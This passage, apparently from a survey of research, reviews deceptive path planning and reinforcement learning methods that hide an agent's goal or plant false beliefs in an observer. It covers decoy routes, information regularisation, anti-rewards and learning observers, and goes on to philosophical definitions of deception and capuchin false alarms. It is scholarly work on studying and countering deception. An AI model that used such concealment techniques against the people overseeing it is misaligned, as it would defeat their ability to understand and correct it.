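| Problem | Plan | Cost | Observer without landmarks | Observer with landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Cheapest | 6.8 | 72% | 31% |
| Grid | Decoy first | 14.0 | 92% | 83% |
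| Blocks | Cheapest | 8.0 | 54% | 33% |
| Blocks | Decoy first | 17.7 | 87% | 79% |
| Deliveries | Cheapest | 13.7 | 44% | 40% |
| Deliveries | Decoy first | 21.3 | 90% | 91% |

On the grid, the weaker observer failed to identify the goal during most of the optimal plan, even though that plan was not designed to mislead it. A high failure rate on a deceptive plan is therefore weak evidence that the deception worked, unless it is compared with the same observer's failure rate on an ordinary plan.

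More deceptive plans generally had a higher plan cost, but some compromises added less. For deliveries, one method first took the agent to a state roughly halfway between the true goal and the candidate goal nearest the start. This raised the plan cost by only 17%, to 16.0, and the observers failed to rank the true goal first for 69% and 54% of the plan.

Masters and Sardina disagree with Price and colleagues about what counts as deceptive. Price and colleagues call an action truthful if it could begin an optimal plan for the true goal from the current state, even if it fits other goals equally well. In their view, an observer who correctly believes that the true goal is one of two has not been deceived. By this definition, the direct route in the grid example contains no deceptive steps, the detour contains three, and the route that visits the decoy first contains six. Biologists have a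 similar disagreement about whether an animal's silence can deceive.

Their measure of value for money divides the share of actions that are deceptive by the share of the plan's cost that deception adds. On an open grid this is always 0.5, because the agent has to undo every deceptive step later. The detour scores (3/20) / (6/20) and the decoy-first route scores (6/26) / (12/26), so the measure doesn't distinguish them. It is more informative for problems such as deliveries, where the best method averaged 0.85.

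### Planning under uncertainty

On real roads, traffic makes travel times unpredictable. An early approach to deception under uncertainty, by Ornik and Topcu (2018), modelled the observer's changing predictions as a random process that depends on the agent's relative distance from each goal. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, instead give every candidate goal a probability and add a parameter, α, for how much inefficiency the observer expects. In simplified form, with equally likely goals to begin with,

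probability of a goal ∝ e<sup>−(extra cost)/α</sup>

At (4,5) on the grid, the agent has taken 9 steps and is 7 steps from the true goal, so a trip there would total 16 steps, 2 more than necessary. A trip to the decoy would need no extra steps. The observer assigns the true goal a 12% probability if α is 1, but 45% if α is 10, in which case the detour has barely misled the observer. When an observer expects agents to wander, no route is misleading, and the program sends the agent straight to its goal.

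Savas and colleagues use linear programming to find the best policy for either exaggerating toward a decoy or staying ambiguous. In a study with 320 people, their exaggerated routes led participants to guess the wrong destination ten times as often as the shortest route did, and twice as often as Dragan and colleagues' method. Going to the decoy first also did well.

In a second study, with 240 people and four candidate goals, the new method did better than going to the decoy nearest the true goal. That decoy lay on the shortest route, so visiting it did nothing to hide the destination. Masters and Sardina's own formula also includes a decoy's distance from the start, and using it might have led to a better choice. On the first guess, the new method misled people about as often as Dragan and colleagues' method did. When people could name two goals, the new method was clearly more deceptive.

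The researchers also planned trips through Manhattan using recorded traffic speeds. When the agent needed at least an 80% chance of arriving within 30 minutes, the program chose a shortest route because there was no time for deception. When the limit was 40 minutes, the agent first crossed the city toward a decoy.

### When the observer is not the one expected

All these planners depend on an accurate model of how the observer reasons. Masters and Sardina assume an observer who does not expect deception, which they consider reasonable for a first encounter. Dragan and colleagues tested repeated encounters by having 51 people guess a robot's goal six times, showing them the answer after each guess. In the first round, exaggerating toward the decoy fooled everyone, while an ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path was significantly more deceptive.

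With only two candidate goals, an observer who knows that the robot always exaggerates toward the decoy can pick the other one. Dragan and colleagues therefore tried a robot that deceived people in the first round and then chose at random between deceiving them and clearly showing its true goal. Over six rounds, this misled people more often than always exaggerating or always staying ambiguous. The researchers expect its advantage over always staying ambiguous to disappear over more rounds, as observers end up guessing.

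Price and colleagues describe a safer method by Kulkarni's group, in which the agent follows the same plan whichever goal it has and departs from it only at the last possible moment. Until then, knowing the method doesn't help the observer. The protection depends on how many goals share the plan, since an observer who guesses is right half the time with two goals and only one time in ten with ten. An observer who already thinks one goal more likely than the others can do better than that.

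The planner's model of the observer's costs can also be wrong. Suppose the observer knows of a fast road up the left edge of the grid, where each step costs half as much. The lowest cost from the start is then 9 to the decoy and 12 to the true goal. At (4,4), both goals are still 6 away, but the cost difference is −3 for the decoy and −6 for the true goal. A planner whose model omits the road would treat the goals as tied, while the observer would already favour the true goal, because an agent heading for the decoy would be expected to take the road.

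Observers can prepare for deception too. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, developed a method whose confidence falls when an agent moves inefficiently, whatever the reason. *Optimizing a Model-Agnostic Measure of Graph Counterdeceptiveness via Reattachment* (2023) uses the last deceptive point to measure how much warning a road network gives an observer, even against the most deceptive route possible. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* that an observer that learns from repeated trips defeats existing route planners.

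## Learning to hide a goal from an observer

A designer can also get an agent to hide its destination by making its reward depend on how much its behaviour reveals. The agent then learns by trial and error how to reach its goal without revealing it, so the designer does not have to plan a route.

### Rewarding an agent for sharing or hiding its goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent to reach a goal that a second agent, the observer, would later have to infer by watching it. The first agent trained alone, without a model of the observer, to maximise

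E[r] + β I(A; G | S)

E[r] is the expected reward from the task. I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between the agent's goal, G, and its action, A, given its current state, S. It measures how much an action reveals about the goal to someone who knows how the agent behaves under each goal. Revealing the goal adds to the agent's total when β is positive and subtracts from it when β is negative.

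In any one state, the formula is the same as for a message's influence on its receiver, with goals in place of messages. It compares each action's probability under a goal with its average probability over all goals.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent can move left or right. It earns 1 point by moving toward its goal and 0.8 by moving away, since it can still get there by a detour. If it moves toward its goal 90% of the time, each action has a probability of 0.5 averaged over the two goals, and the action carries 0.9 log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub>(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits of information about the goal.

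| Moves toward its goal | Reward | Information (bits) | Total if β = 0.25 | Total if β = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.53 | 1.11 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With a negative β, the agent does best by leaning slightly toward its goal, because hiding the goal completely would lose more reward than the extra concealment is worth. An agent can also hide its goal without acting randomly. If it always moves left, whatever its goal, it reveals nothing and earns 0.90.

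An agent that always starts in the wrong direction is fully informative, like a light that always points away from food. The measure therefore penalises exaggeration toward a decoy as heavily as honesty. If the information is zero, no observer can use the action to guess the goal better than chance. An observer with limited ability may learn less than the measure allows.

Strouse and colleagues also tried a version for observers that see where the agent is but not what it does. This version uses the mutual information between goal and state, which requires counting how often the agent visits each state under each goal.

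Strouse and colleagues first tested their agents on a 5 × 5 grid with a goal in each top corner, one worth +1 and the other −1. With β at 0.025, the agent revealed the correct corner on its first move. With β at −0.025, it went straight up as far as it could before turning, which hid the goal for as long as possible without lengthening the route. They then froze the agents' policies and trained observers to find the goal by watching the agents move. Even the best of ten observers took about 30% longer when the agent hid its goal than when it shared it.

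In the second test, hiding the goal meant giving up some reward. The agent had to fetch a key before it could open the correct door. Each of the nearest keys opened only one door, so the agent's choice of key revealed its goal. A master key opened both doors but required a longer route. With β at −0.25, the agent learned to take the master key in about half of the initialisations. Observers then reached the door first, or tied, in much less than half of episodes, compared with nearly all episodes when the agent took the shortest route.

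### Keeping several goals plausible

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, gave their agent one real goal, several decoys and a value function for each. A value function, Q, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The agent uses these functions to predict what an observer will think:

Δ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [Q<sub>i</sub>(action taken) − Q<sub>i</sub>(best action)]

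probability of goal i ∝ e<sup>Δ<sub>i</sub></sup>

Δ<sub>i</sub> is zero if every action so far was ideal for goal i, and falls as the actions become less suitable for it.

Suppose one action is the best for the true goal but scores 2 points below the best action for the decoy, while another scores 1 point below the best for either goal. After the first action, the observer would give the true goal a probability of 88%. After the second, it would give both goals 50%. The agent takes the second because it picks the action that leaves the observer most uncertain. It considers only actions that make progress toward its true goal, and it stops considering a decoy once an action no longer makes progress toward that decoy. Without the last rule, the agent tended to zigzag between goals.

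Liu and colleagues compared this "ambiguity model" with an "irrationality model", which rewards behaviour that is inefficient for every candidate goal. They tested both on 40 route-planning problems and ten Pac-Man maps. They scored deception as the probability the observer gave the leading decoy minus the probability it gave the true goal, averaged over the route. The honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16, and two versions of the irrationality model −0.13 and −0.009. All the averages are negative, so even the deceptive agents generally left the true goal looking more likely than any decoy, though by a smaller margin than the honest agent did.

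The ambiguity model took shorter routes than the irrationality model, whose more deceptive version sometimes travelled over four times as far as the honest agent.

Liu and colleagues also asked 69 people to guess the agent's destination, after warning them that it might try to hide it. After a quarter of the route, their guesses were close to random even for the honest agent. After three quarters, with three possible goals, they guessed the ambiguity model's destination slightly more accurately than the honest agent's, but the difference was less than 3% and the researchers attributed it to noise. The deceptive agents were more effective with five possible goals. Early in the route, people who expected a trick also tended to think the honest agent was going somewhere else.

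### Learning without a model of the environment

For the route-planning tests, Liu and colleagues calculated the value functions from a complete model of the environment. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity model did badly when it had to learn these functions from experience. It learned each one from honest trips to a single goal, so its estimates were accurate along those routes but poor between them, where an ambiguous route runs. There the agent wandered and sometimes never reached its goal.

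Lewis and Miller solved this by training all the value functions together and using the deceptive policy to choose the practice moves, so the agent gained experience in the places it would later visit. Its choices were fairly random at first and became less so, and it used every move to improve all the value functions. The table gives averages for 40 grid problems. The last column shows the number of steps after the last deceptive point.

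| Agent | Observer's probability for the true goal | Route cost | Steps after last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.74 | 60.6 | 29.0 |
| Ambiguity model, calculated values | 0.65 | 69.7 | 21.8 |
| Ambiguity model, learned values | 0.61 | 124 | 80.0 |
| Lewis and Miller's agent | 0.62 | 76.1 | 24.9 |

Their agent was about as deceptive as the version with calculated values, and its routes had a 26% higher path cost than honest ones. The ambiguity model with learned values has the lowest probability in the table, but the trips on which it never reached its goal distort that figure.

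Lewis and Miller then added a pirate that guesses the agent's goal and tries to get there first. On the grids, the pirate caught their agent in 54.0% of trials, the honest agent in 64.5%, and the ambiguity model in 57.1% with calculated values and 79.5% with learned ones. The improvement over the honest agent was smaller than they had expected because some deceptive detours slowed the agent but hardly delayed the pirate. Some of these detours made the pirate less sure of the true goal without changing its best guess, and others sent it toward a decoy that was on the pirate's way to the true goal.

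### Taking the habit to new maps

Lewis and Miller's agent has to train again for each new problem. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) trained policies that carry over to new maps. Their graph neural network combines information about neighbouring locations, whereas Blumenkamp and Prorok's combined teammates' messages. The agent observes only locations within a few steps. Its input for each one is whether it has been there, the distances from there to the true goal and the decoy, and the time remaining.

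The agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for running out of time. It also earns a deception bonus at each new location. One policy learned to exaggerate, with a bonus equal to the observer's probability for the decoy minus its probability for the true goal. The other learned to be ambiguous:

bonus = 1 − |distance to decoy − distance to true goal| / distance between the goals

In the earlier grid example, the goals are 12 steps apart. The bonus is 1 at the point 6 steps from both goals, and falls to 0.83 one step further along the direct route, where the distances are 5 and 7. An agent that doesn't arrive in time loses its bonuses, so it can't gain by deceiving forever.

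The time limit controls how far the agent detours to deceive. The exaggerating policy took the shortest route when it had no spare steps, and made progressively larger detours when it had 30, 60 or 90. Fatemi and colleagues trained the policies for 98,304 episodes on six grids, the largest 16 × 16. Without further training, they also produced deceptive-looking routes on larger grids and in a simulated forest.

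The evidence for this is mostly learning curves and pictures of routes. For the pictures of new grids, Fatemi and colleagues chose the start and goal positions by hand to show the deception at its best. They didn't test whether people misjudged the routes.

### Observers that watch many trips

An agent that reveals little about its goal with each move can still give the goal away over many moves. In the two-goal example, an agent that moves toward its goal 60% of the time reveals 0.03 bits per move. If it kept the same goal for 100 such moves, an observer could identify the goal about 98% of the time by counting the moves toward each goal.

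One existing method makes an agent's behaviour as random as possible while guaranteeing a minimum reward. The agent still favours what it values more, and an observer can exploit this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) prove that such an observer can recover how the agent would rank every possible policy if the observer knows how often the agent takes each action in each state.

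Suppose three sites are worth 3, 2 and 1 to wildlife rangers, who choose where to patrol at random with probabilities proportional to e<sup>value</sup>. They visit the sites 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A poacher watching them can't be sure where they'll go next but can soon tell which site they value most.

Chirra and colleagues propose an "anti-reward" that draws the agent toward inferior behaviour, so that observers will mistake this behaviour for what the agent values. Their method gives observers false information about the agent's goal instead of withholding information. They report that it also worked against two observers designed to account for deception.

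*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a designer lead the observer to any false belief about the agent's objective, to a particular false belief, or to the belief that a real and a false objective explain the behaviour equally well. In simulations of network defence, all three kinds of deception misled observers while keeping at least 98% of the reward available without deception. Deception can therefore sacrifice much less reward than it did in the route-planning tests, at least when many policies earn nearly the same reward.

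### Observers that can intervene

*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) considers an observer that can place an obstacle in the agent's way. The observer chooses the obstacle it expects to lengthen the trip most, given its beliefs about the agent's goal. Deception benefits the agent only if it changes that choice.

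Suppose the agent is going to the left of two goals, each normally 10 steps away. Blocking the left road would make the trip to the left goal 20 steps long, and blocking the right road would make the trip to the right goal 18. If the observer gives the left goal a probability of p, it expects an average trip of

10 + 10p steps if it blocks the left road

18 − 8p steps if it blocks the right road

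It blocks the left road only when p is above 0.44. Below that, making the observer even more wrong gains the agent nothing.

Suttle and colleagues offer two objectives. The first minimises the agent's own trip after the observer has acted on its belief, so any p below 0.44 is equally good. The second minimises the longest average trip that the observer believes it can cause. That trip is shortest, at 14.4 steps, when p is 0.44 and the observer has no reason to prefer one road to the other. The first objective corresponds roughly to exaggeration and the second to ambiguity.

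Their method uses linear programming and a complete model of the environment, so the agent plans instead of learning. They compared it on two grids with the methods of Savas and colleagues, which ignore interventions, and with a cautious planner that prepares for the worst possible obstacle. Deception mattered most if the observer intervened during steps 1–5 on the first grid or steps 19–30 on the second. During these periods, the new methods usually led to shorter trips than those of Savas and colleagues and did about as well as the cautious planner or better, although the older ambiguous routes did better after step 26 on the second grid. Outside these periods the results were mixed, and the older methods did better on the first grid.

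### Whether concealment survives a learning observer

The observer in Suttle and colleagues' model can act, but it always interprets movement in the same way. Cao and colleagues used an observer that learns, a neural network first trained on shortest routes. On each trip, it received the first 40–60% of the agent's route and assigned a probability to each of five goals. It then received the rest of the route and the true goal, and updated itself. The agent received the observer's probabilities after each trip and could adjust too. They ran 400 trips per experiment, on grids of 49 × 49 and 100 × 100, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

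The methods of Liu and colleagues and of Lewis and Miller lost their effect as the observer learned to associate particular routes with particular goals. An agent that updated its policy after every trip also fell behind, because each update adapted it to an observer that had since changed. Cao and colleagues' method adds another update every two trips, which adjusts the starting policy for the next round of updates. Throughout the 400 trips, the observer assigned the true goal a lower probability under this method than under any other, though the routes were slightly longer.

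They also tested the trained agents and observers in the pirate game after 50, 200 and 400 trips. The pirate caught every kind of agent more often as its observer gained experience. The increase was slowest against Cao and colleagues' agent, whose continued learning slowed the loss of concealment but did not stop it.

It isn't clear why their method did better. Cao and colleagues argue mathematically that it anticipates how the observer will learn, but the argument relies on second-order terms, and the program they tested leaves out such terms to save computation. The method may have done better simply because it produced more varied routes. The paper also gives two accounts of when the true goal is drawn. One has it drawn at the start of each trip, and the other has it drawn with the starting point at the start of the experiment. If the goal stayed the same for all 400 trips, the observer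 could have learned to name it without looking at the route.

Strouse and colleagues' grid experiment gives a more encouraging result for concealment. Their observers trained for 200,000 steps against a fixed agent, and hiding still slowed them down. The agent moved up the grid the same way whichever corner it was heading for, so the observer could learn nothing about the goal until the routes separated, as with the shared plans of Kulkarni's group. Behaviour that relies on the observer's mistaken expectations, by contrast, stops working once the observer corrects them.

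### Proposed uses

Most of the proposed uses involve someone who can't avoid being watched. Lewis and Miller and Liu and colleagues mention military commanders who need to conceal where troops are going, and Cao and colleagues mention trucks that carry cash. Chirra and colleagues add police patrols to their example of wildlife rangers. Kim and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's daily trips can reveal when its owner is away from home, and also suggest protecting supply routes and computer networks. Strouse and colleagues suggest financial trading, where practising against real competitors would be expensive. All the tests used simulations, mostly of simple grids, so they don't show how well these methods would work in practice.

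Lewis and Miller consider it more ethically acceptable for an agent to hide its own objective for privacy than to mislead people about the outside world, but they warn that others could use the same methods against vulnerable people.

### Whether agents would learn this unprompted

In nearly all these systems, the designer wrote concealment into the objective. Strouse and colleagues also trained agents without this incentive, by setting β to zero. On the open grid, these agents mixed revealing and hiding moves in a way that depended on chance during training. In the key game, they never took the master key, and observers almost always reached the door before them or at the same time.

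Reward alone might still produce concealment, because these agents trained by themselves and so gained nothing by hiding. The robots that hid food and the impostor that learned to attack unseen both developed alongside others that could exploit what they revealed. The robots' incentive to stop emitting light also weakened as other robots became less attracted to it. A fixed bonus for concealment would not weaken in this way, so an agent would keep hiding from an observer that had stopped watching.

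Suttle and colleagues come closer to unprompted deception. Their agent gets no separate reward for misleading anyone and only tries to keep its trip short, so it deceives when that helps. But they still give it a model of the observer's beliefs and a program that calculates the route. They also cite studies of games in which deceptive signals are part of an equilibrium, with no bonus for deception and no naïve observer. Training the agent and observer together in the key game, with points only for reaching the door first, could help show whether learning agents would find such signals.

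## Whether deception requires a model of other minds

The robots that switched off their lights at the food could not work out what their rivals knew. Many people would say that deceiving others requires thinking about what they believe. By that standard, these robots did not deceive their rivals.

### The argument from simple controllers

The opposing argument has three steps:

1. The robot's controller calculates its outputs directly from its inputs, and nothing in it stands for what another robot believes.
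2. The robot's behaviour leaves its rivals less well informed, and it evolved because this benefited earlier robots that behaved the same way.
3. Selection can therefore produce misleading behaviour in an agent that has no model of another mind.

The first step is hard to dispute. An internal state that represented a rival's belief would have to change when the belief changed. The connection from the food sensor to the light has the same weight whether the rivals are still searching or have just found the food. The camera detects other robots' lights, but rivals that look the same to it affect the controller in the same way, whatever they have detected.

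The second step holds for withholding information. The experiments support well the claim that the robots did this, but it is less certain that they also sent false signals. For anyone who doubts that silence can mislead, the Avida programs that halted when tested are another example, because they gave a false impression of slow replication. The harmless kingsnake's stripes also mislead predators, without any controller.

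A critic could accept both steps but argue that the robots' evolutionary history supplies the model. Selection worked against robots whose lights drew rivals to the food, so the surviving weights carry information about how rivals respond. That information covers only the rivals' behaviour, not their beliefs, and the robot can't consult or revise it. If someone moved an evolved robot into a group that could not see blue light, it should still withhold its light near the food, even though the others would never have noticed it.

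The same distinction applies to designed and trained agents. A route planner that hides its destination contains its designers' model of the observer. The trained red soldier in the game Rescue the General has no such model, because the network that predicted other players' beliefs was used only during training. An agent can therefore behave as if it tracks beliefs because its training process tracked them.

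Misleading behaviour doesn't require the agent itself to have a model of another mind. Whether such behaviour is deception depends on the definition.

### Definitions based on probabilities and benefit

*Deception as Mimicry* divides philosophers' definitions of deception into those for humans and more general ones that also cover other organisms. The traditional human definition is intentionally causing a false belief. The general accounts replace intention with benefit to the sender. Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that this condition excludes accidents, as any definition must, because a misleading signal that persists due to its benefit to the sender is not accidental.

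In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. In his account, a misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis illustrate one of his games with an imaginary species in which a female signals her type and a male then chooses where to mate. The table gives her payoff, then his.

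| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the three types are equally common, and that terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal while aquatic females use another. A male that receives the shared signal does best by choosing the beach. An amphibious female that sends it deceives him by Skyrms's definition. Her signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial from a third to a half, and she gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, while he gets 8 instead of 10.

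Fallis and Lewis disagree, arguing that a signal can raise the probability of something false without misleading anyone. If a ball is under one of three cups and you turn over an empty one, the probability rises for both of the others, including the wrong one, but you have only learned something true. The shared signal likewise raises the probability of the wrong type by correctly ruling out the aquatic one. Skyrms had used a variant of this game to argue, against Kant, that universal deception could be stable, but Fallis and Lewis reply that nobody in that variant is misled.

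Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* similarly objects that definitions like Skyrms's can class fully cooperative signalling as manipulation, because they judge each signal separately instead of the whole code. In the mating game, for example, the male would always choose the water if there were no signals, for average payoffs of 4 to the female and 6.7 to him. Both do better with the shared signal, averaging 10 and 8.7.

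Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's general idea but require a misleading signal to make the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. In their main example, terrestrial and amphibious females have separate signals, but each type sends the other's signal two times in nine. When an amphibious female sends the "terrestrial" signal, she lowers the male's probability that she is amphibious from 33% to 22%, so they class the signal as deceptive. But the male chooses the beach after either signal, as he did when both types shared one signal, so it is hard to see how any benefit to her could explain the lie.

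Their second example avoids this problem. Amphibious females have only two signals to choose from, and they gain 5 by posing as terrestrial but only 2 by being honest, so selection spreads the lie. It misleads males when two in seven amphibious females tell it, but stops misleading them once all amphibious females do, because the signal then just means "terrestrial or amphibious".

Predatory fireflies of the genus *Photuris* pose the same problem. The females imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Suppose that on a given night a male has a 1% chance of being near a female of his own kind and a 0.2% chance of being near a predator, and that both always flash. Once he sees a flash, those probabilities rise to 83% and 17%. If the flash came from a predator, it has raised the probability of the truth, that a predator is nearby, from 0.2% to 17%,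 yet the male still flies over and gets eaten.

Fallis and Lewis concluded that once males have adapted to the mimicry, the flash is sneaky but not deceptive. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether a lie stops being a lie once everyone has allowed for it. In the later paper *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis propose a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver. A definition based on the receiver's behaviour leads to the same conclusion more directly, because the male acts as he would if a mate were there.

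### Other tests for a deceptive signal

Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, proposed asking whether a use of a signal helps to maintain the signalling system. According to Fallis and Lewis, he considers a use deceptive if it would undermine the system by becoming more common. False alarms fit this well, since listeners would eventually ignore alarms if false ones became common.

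Fallis and Lewis object that some honest signals would also fail the test. If amphibious females in their main example sent their own signal more than eight times in nine, the signal would become more truthful, and males would therefore start taking them to the water instead of the beach. Martínez makes the converse objection in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, using games where deceptive signals can be as frequent as one likes without undermining the transfer of information.

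Gregory McWhirter suggested that a deceiver uses a signal differently from the average sender. This account fits a lone liar in an honest population, but it excludes any lie that the whole population tells equally often.

Ward and colleagues (2023) brought intention back in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. They use causal games, which are diagrams of how agents' decisions affect one another and their payoffs. A sender deceives a receiver if it intentionally causes the receiver to believe something false that the sender itself does not believe. They define both mental terms by behaviour:

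- **Belief:** an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would act differently if it had observed it to be false.
- **Intention:** an agent intends an effect if, were that effect guaranteed anyway, some other policy would have served it at least as well.

Suppose a convoy takes a detour so that an enemy will wait at the wrong place. If the enemy were certain to wait there whatever the convoy did, the shortest route would be at least as good. Misleading the enemy is therefore a reason for the detour, so by this definition the convoy intends to mislead.

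### Three agents under each definition

The table applies these definitions to a robot that turns off its light at the food, a planner that heads toward a decoy, and a red soldier rewarded for lowering suspicion. It assumes that the observer and the blue soldiers act on their mistakes in ways that help the deceiver.

| Definition | Robot | Planner | Red soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcy and Nowicki | Doubtful, though Hauser would say yes | Yes | Yes |
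| Skyrms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fallis and Lewis | No | Yes | Yes |
| Godfrey-Smith | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Ward and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Does the finished agent model the receiver?** | No | Yes, with a model its designers wrote | No, only the training program did |

Surprisingly, the robot does not seem to be deceptive under Skyrms's test. Suppose robots are lit 10% of the time at the food and 40% of the time elsewhere, and are equally likely to be in either place. A receiver that knew these figures would give a dark robot a 60% chance of being at the food, so darkness would be weak evidence that the robot was there. The robot probably is deceptive under Godfrey-Smith's test, because attraction to blue light weakened as robots evolved to go dark.

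The robot might even pass Ward and colleagues' test of intention if its score counts as its goal, since it would have no need to turn off its light if rivals were certain to stay away. But it doesn't meet their definition of deception, because its rivals lack information but don't act as though anything false were true.

The verdicts on the planner depend on the observer. An observer that knows the planner always heads for the decoy would not be misled. A planner that stays ambiguous would get mostly the same verdicts as the robot.

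The definitions therefore disagree mainly about whether withholding counts as deception. None of the classifications depends on whether the agent has a model of the receiver, and the red soldier counts as deceptive without such a model even under the intentional definition.

### Whether the word smuggles in intention

Words such as "hide" and "lure" describe what people do on purpose, so someone who reads that a robot hides food may assume it has more mental ability than a controller of 33 numbers can support. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan warned against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough, a rule known as Morgan's canon. The robot's behaviour can be explained by a negative connection from its food sensor to its light.

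Describing the robot as if it had intentions also leads to wrong predictions. A person who hides food from rivals will stop when the rivals leave or there is plenty for everyone. The robot's light depends on its food sensor and camera, which can't detect whether there is enough food for everyone.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a more permissive view. His "intentional stance" treats a complex system as if it had beliefs and goals whenever that helps to predict it. Noble and Cliff (1996), in *On Simulating the Evolution of Communication*, apply this to simulated agents. They argue that communication is an intentional concept, so any attempt to study it without an intentional framework will be incoherent, though they don't claim that animals have intentions. They also cite the philosopher Rom Harré's account of primatologists who tried to avoid intentional language for the sake of objectivity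 but ended up using it.

Noble and Cliff's own experiment shows the limits of this defence. They repeated an earlier simulation in which organisms earned points by responding correctly to one another's signals. Each organism was a table with 64 entries, one for each combination of private observation and signal. Populations scored an average of 12.7 when they could communicate and 6.7 when the program scrambled their signals. The organisms were clearly communicating, but anyone could read an organism's table and know everything it would do. Dennett accepts that mechanical explanations become more plausible as systems get simpler, and that there is no sharp point at which to switch to them.

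For many purposes, only the function of a behaviour matters. Predicting whether robots will hide food requires knowing how crowded the food gets, how closely related the robots are and how they respond to light. Researchers have also countered deception without needing to decide whether it was intentional. Ofria defeated the Avida programs with a better filter, and Blumenkamp and Prorok defeated their self-interested agent by retraining its teammates.

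The function of a signal predicts an agent's behaviour less reliably in new circumstances. An agent that follows a fixed habit and one that works out what its receivers believe can mislead equally well in the setting that shaped them, but behave quite differently elsewhere. Biologists have tried to distinguish the two in animals.

### Monkeys that give false alarms

Tufted capuchin monkeys give a call known as a "hiccup" when they see a cat or a snake. Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, tested whether they also use it to get food. He put pieces of banana on platforms hung from trees in an Argentine forest and watched individual monkeys during 321 experiments. He counted a call as a false alarm only if he could find no threat, no other monkey had just given a call or attacked the caller, and the caller showed no other sign of fear.

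He recorded 25 false alarms, 24 of them from low-ranking monkeys, which dominant monkeys can keep off the platforms. Monkeys called more often when the food was on only a few platforms. Callers were within 2 metres of food in 20 cases, although they spent only about 43% of their time that close. The calls made other monkeys flee in ten cases, and the caller probably got more food in seven of those.

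This is good evidence of functional deception. Wheeler lists three mechanisms that could produce it:

- The caller understands what the others will believe.
- It once called by chance, got food when the others fled, and learned to associate calling with food.
- Competing with dominant monkeys is stressful, and stress triggers the call.

An earlier study found that stressed captive capuchins hiccupped more, but Wheeler and two colleagues later found no link between false alarms and stress hormones. Kean, Tiddi and colleagues, in *Feeling anxious?*, used scratching as a better sign of anxiety. The eight wild monkeys that gave false alarms scratched 0.45 times a minute at the platforms and 0.26 times elsewhere. But monkeys that never called also scratched more at the platforms (0.42 against 0.32). Six callers gave more false alarms but tended to scratch less when the food was concentrated on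 one or two platforms.

Kean and colleagues conclude that anxiety seems necessary for a false alarm but doesn't explain who calls or when. They leave open the possibility that the caller wants the others to leave, which philosophers call a first-order intention. A second-order intention, wanting the others to believe there is a predator, would require a model of their minds. Learning from past rewards could also explain the pattern. The evidence for anxiety is only correlational, so Kean and colleagues suggest using drugs to raise or lower anxiety and seeing whether calling changes.

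The listeners' behaviour is similarly hard to interpret. During competitive feeding, capuchins ignored about 70% of hiccup calls. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, played recordings to monkeys that were not competing for food. The monkeys reacted to 11 of 12 false alarms and 10 of 12 real ones, so they were evidently not telling the calls apart by sound. Either they trusted hiccups less when food was at stake, or they trusted them just as much but were unwilling to leave the food.

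Ignoring alarm calls would be a defence against deception only if the listeners did it out of distrust. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt propose testing for distrust with "barks", the alarm calls for birds of prey, which capuchins don't seem to fake. If capuchins also ignore barks while competing for food, they probably don't ignore hiccups out of distrust. Other primates may respond differently to deceptive alarms. In *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found that these monkeys also gave deceptive alarms, but that listeners responded more often when competition was high.

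### What a model of the receiver adds

Simulations avoid some of this uncertainty because the designer can decide whether agents model one another. Alon, Schulz, Rosenschein and Dayan did this in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023). A buyer's actions show a seller what the buyer likes, and the seller can use this against the buyer. Each agent has a nested model of the other, which can include the other's model of it.

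Suppose a buyer first takes a free sample of fruit and then buys a crate. An apple sample is worth 2 to it and an orange 1, while a crate of apples is worth 20 and a crate of oranges 10. Each extra layer of modelling changes what the agents do:

1. A buyer that doesn't think about the seller takes the apple.
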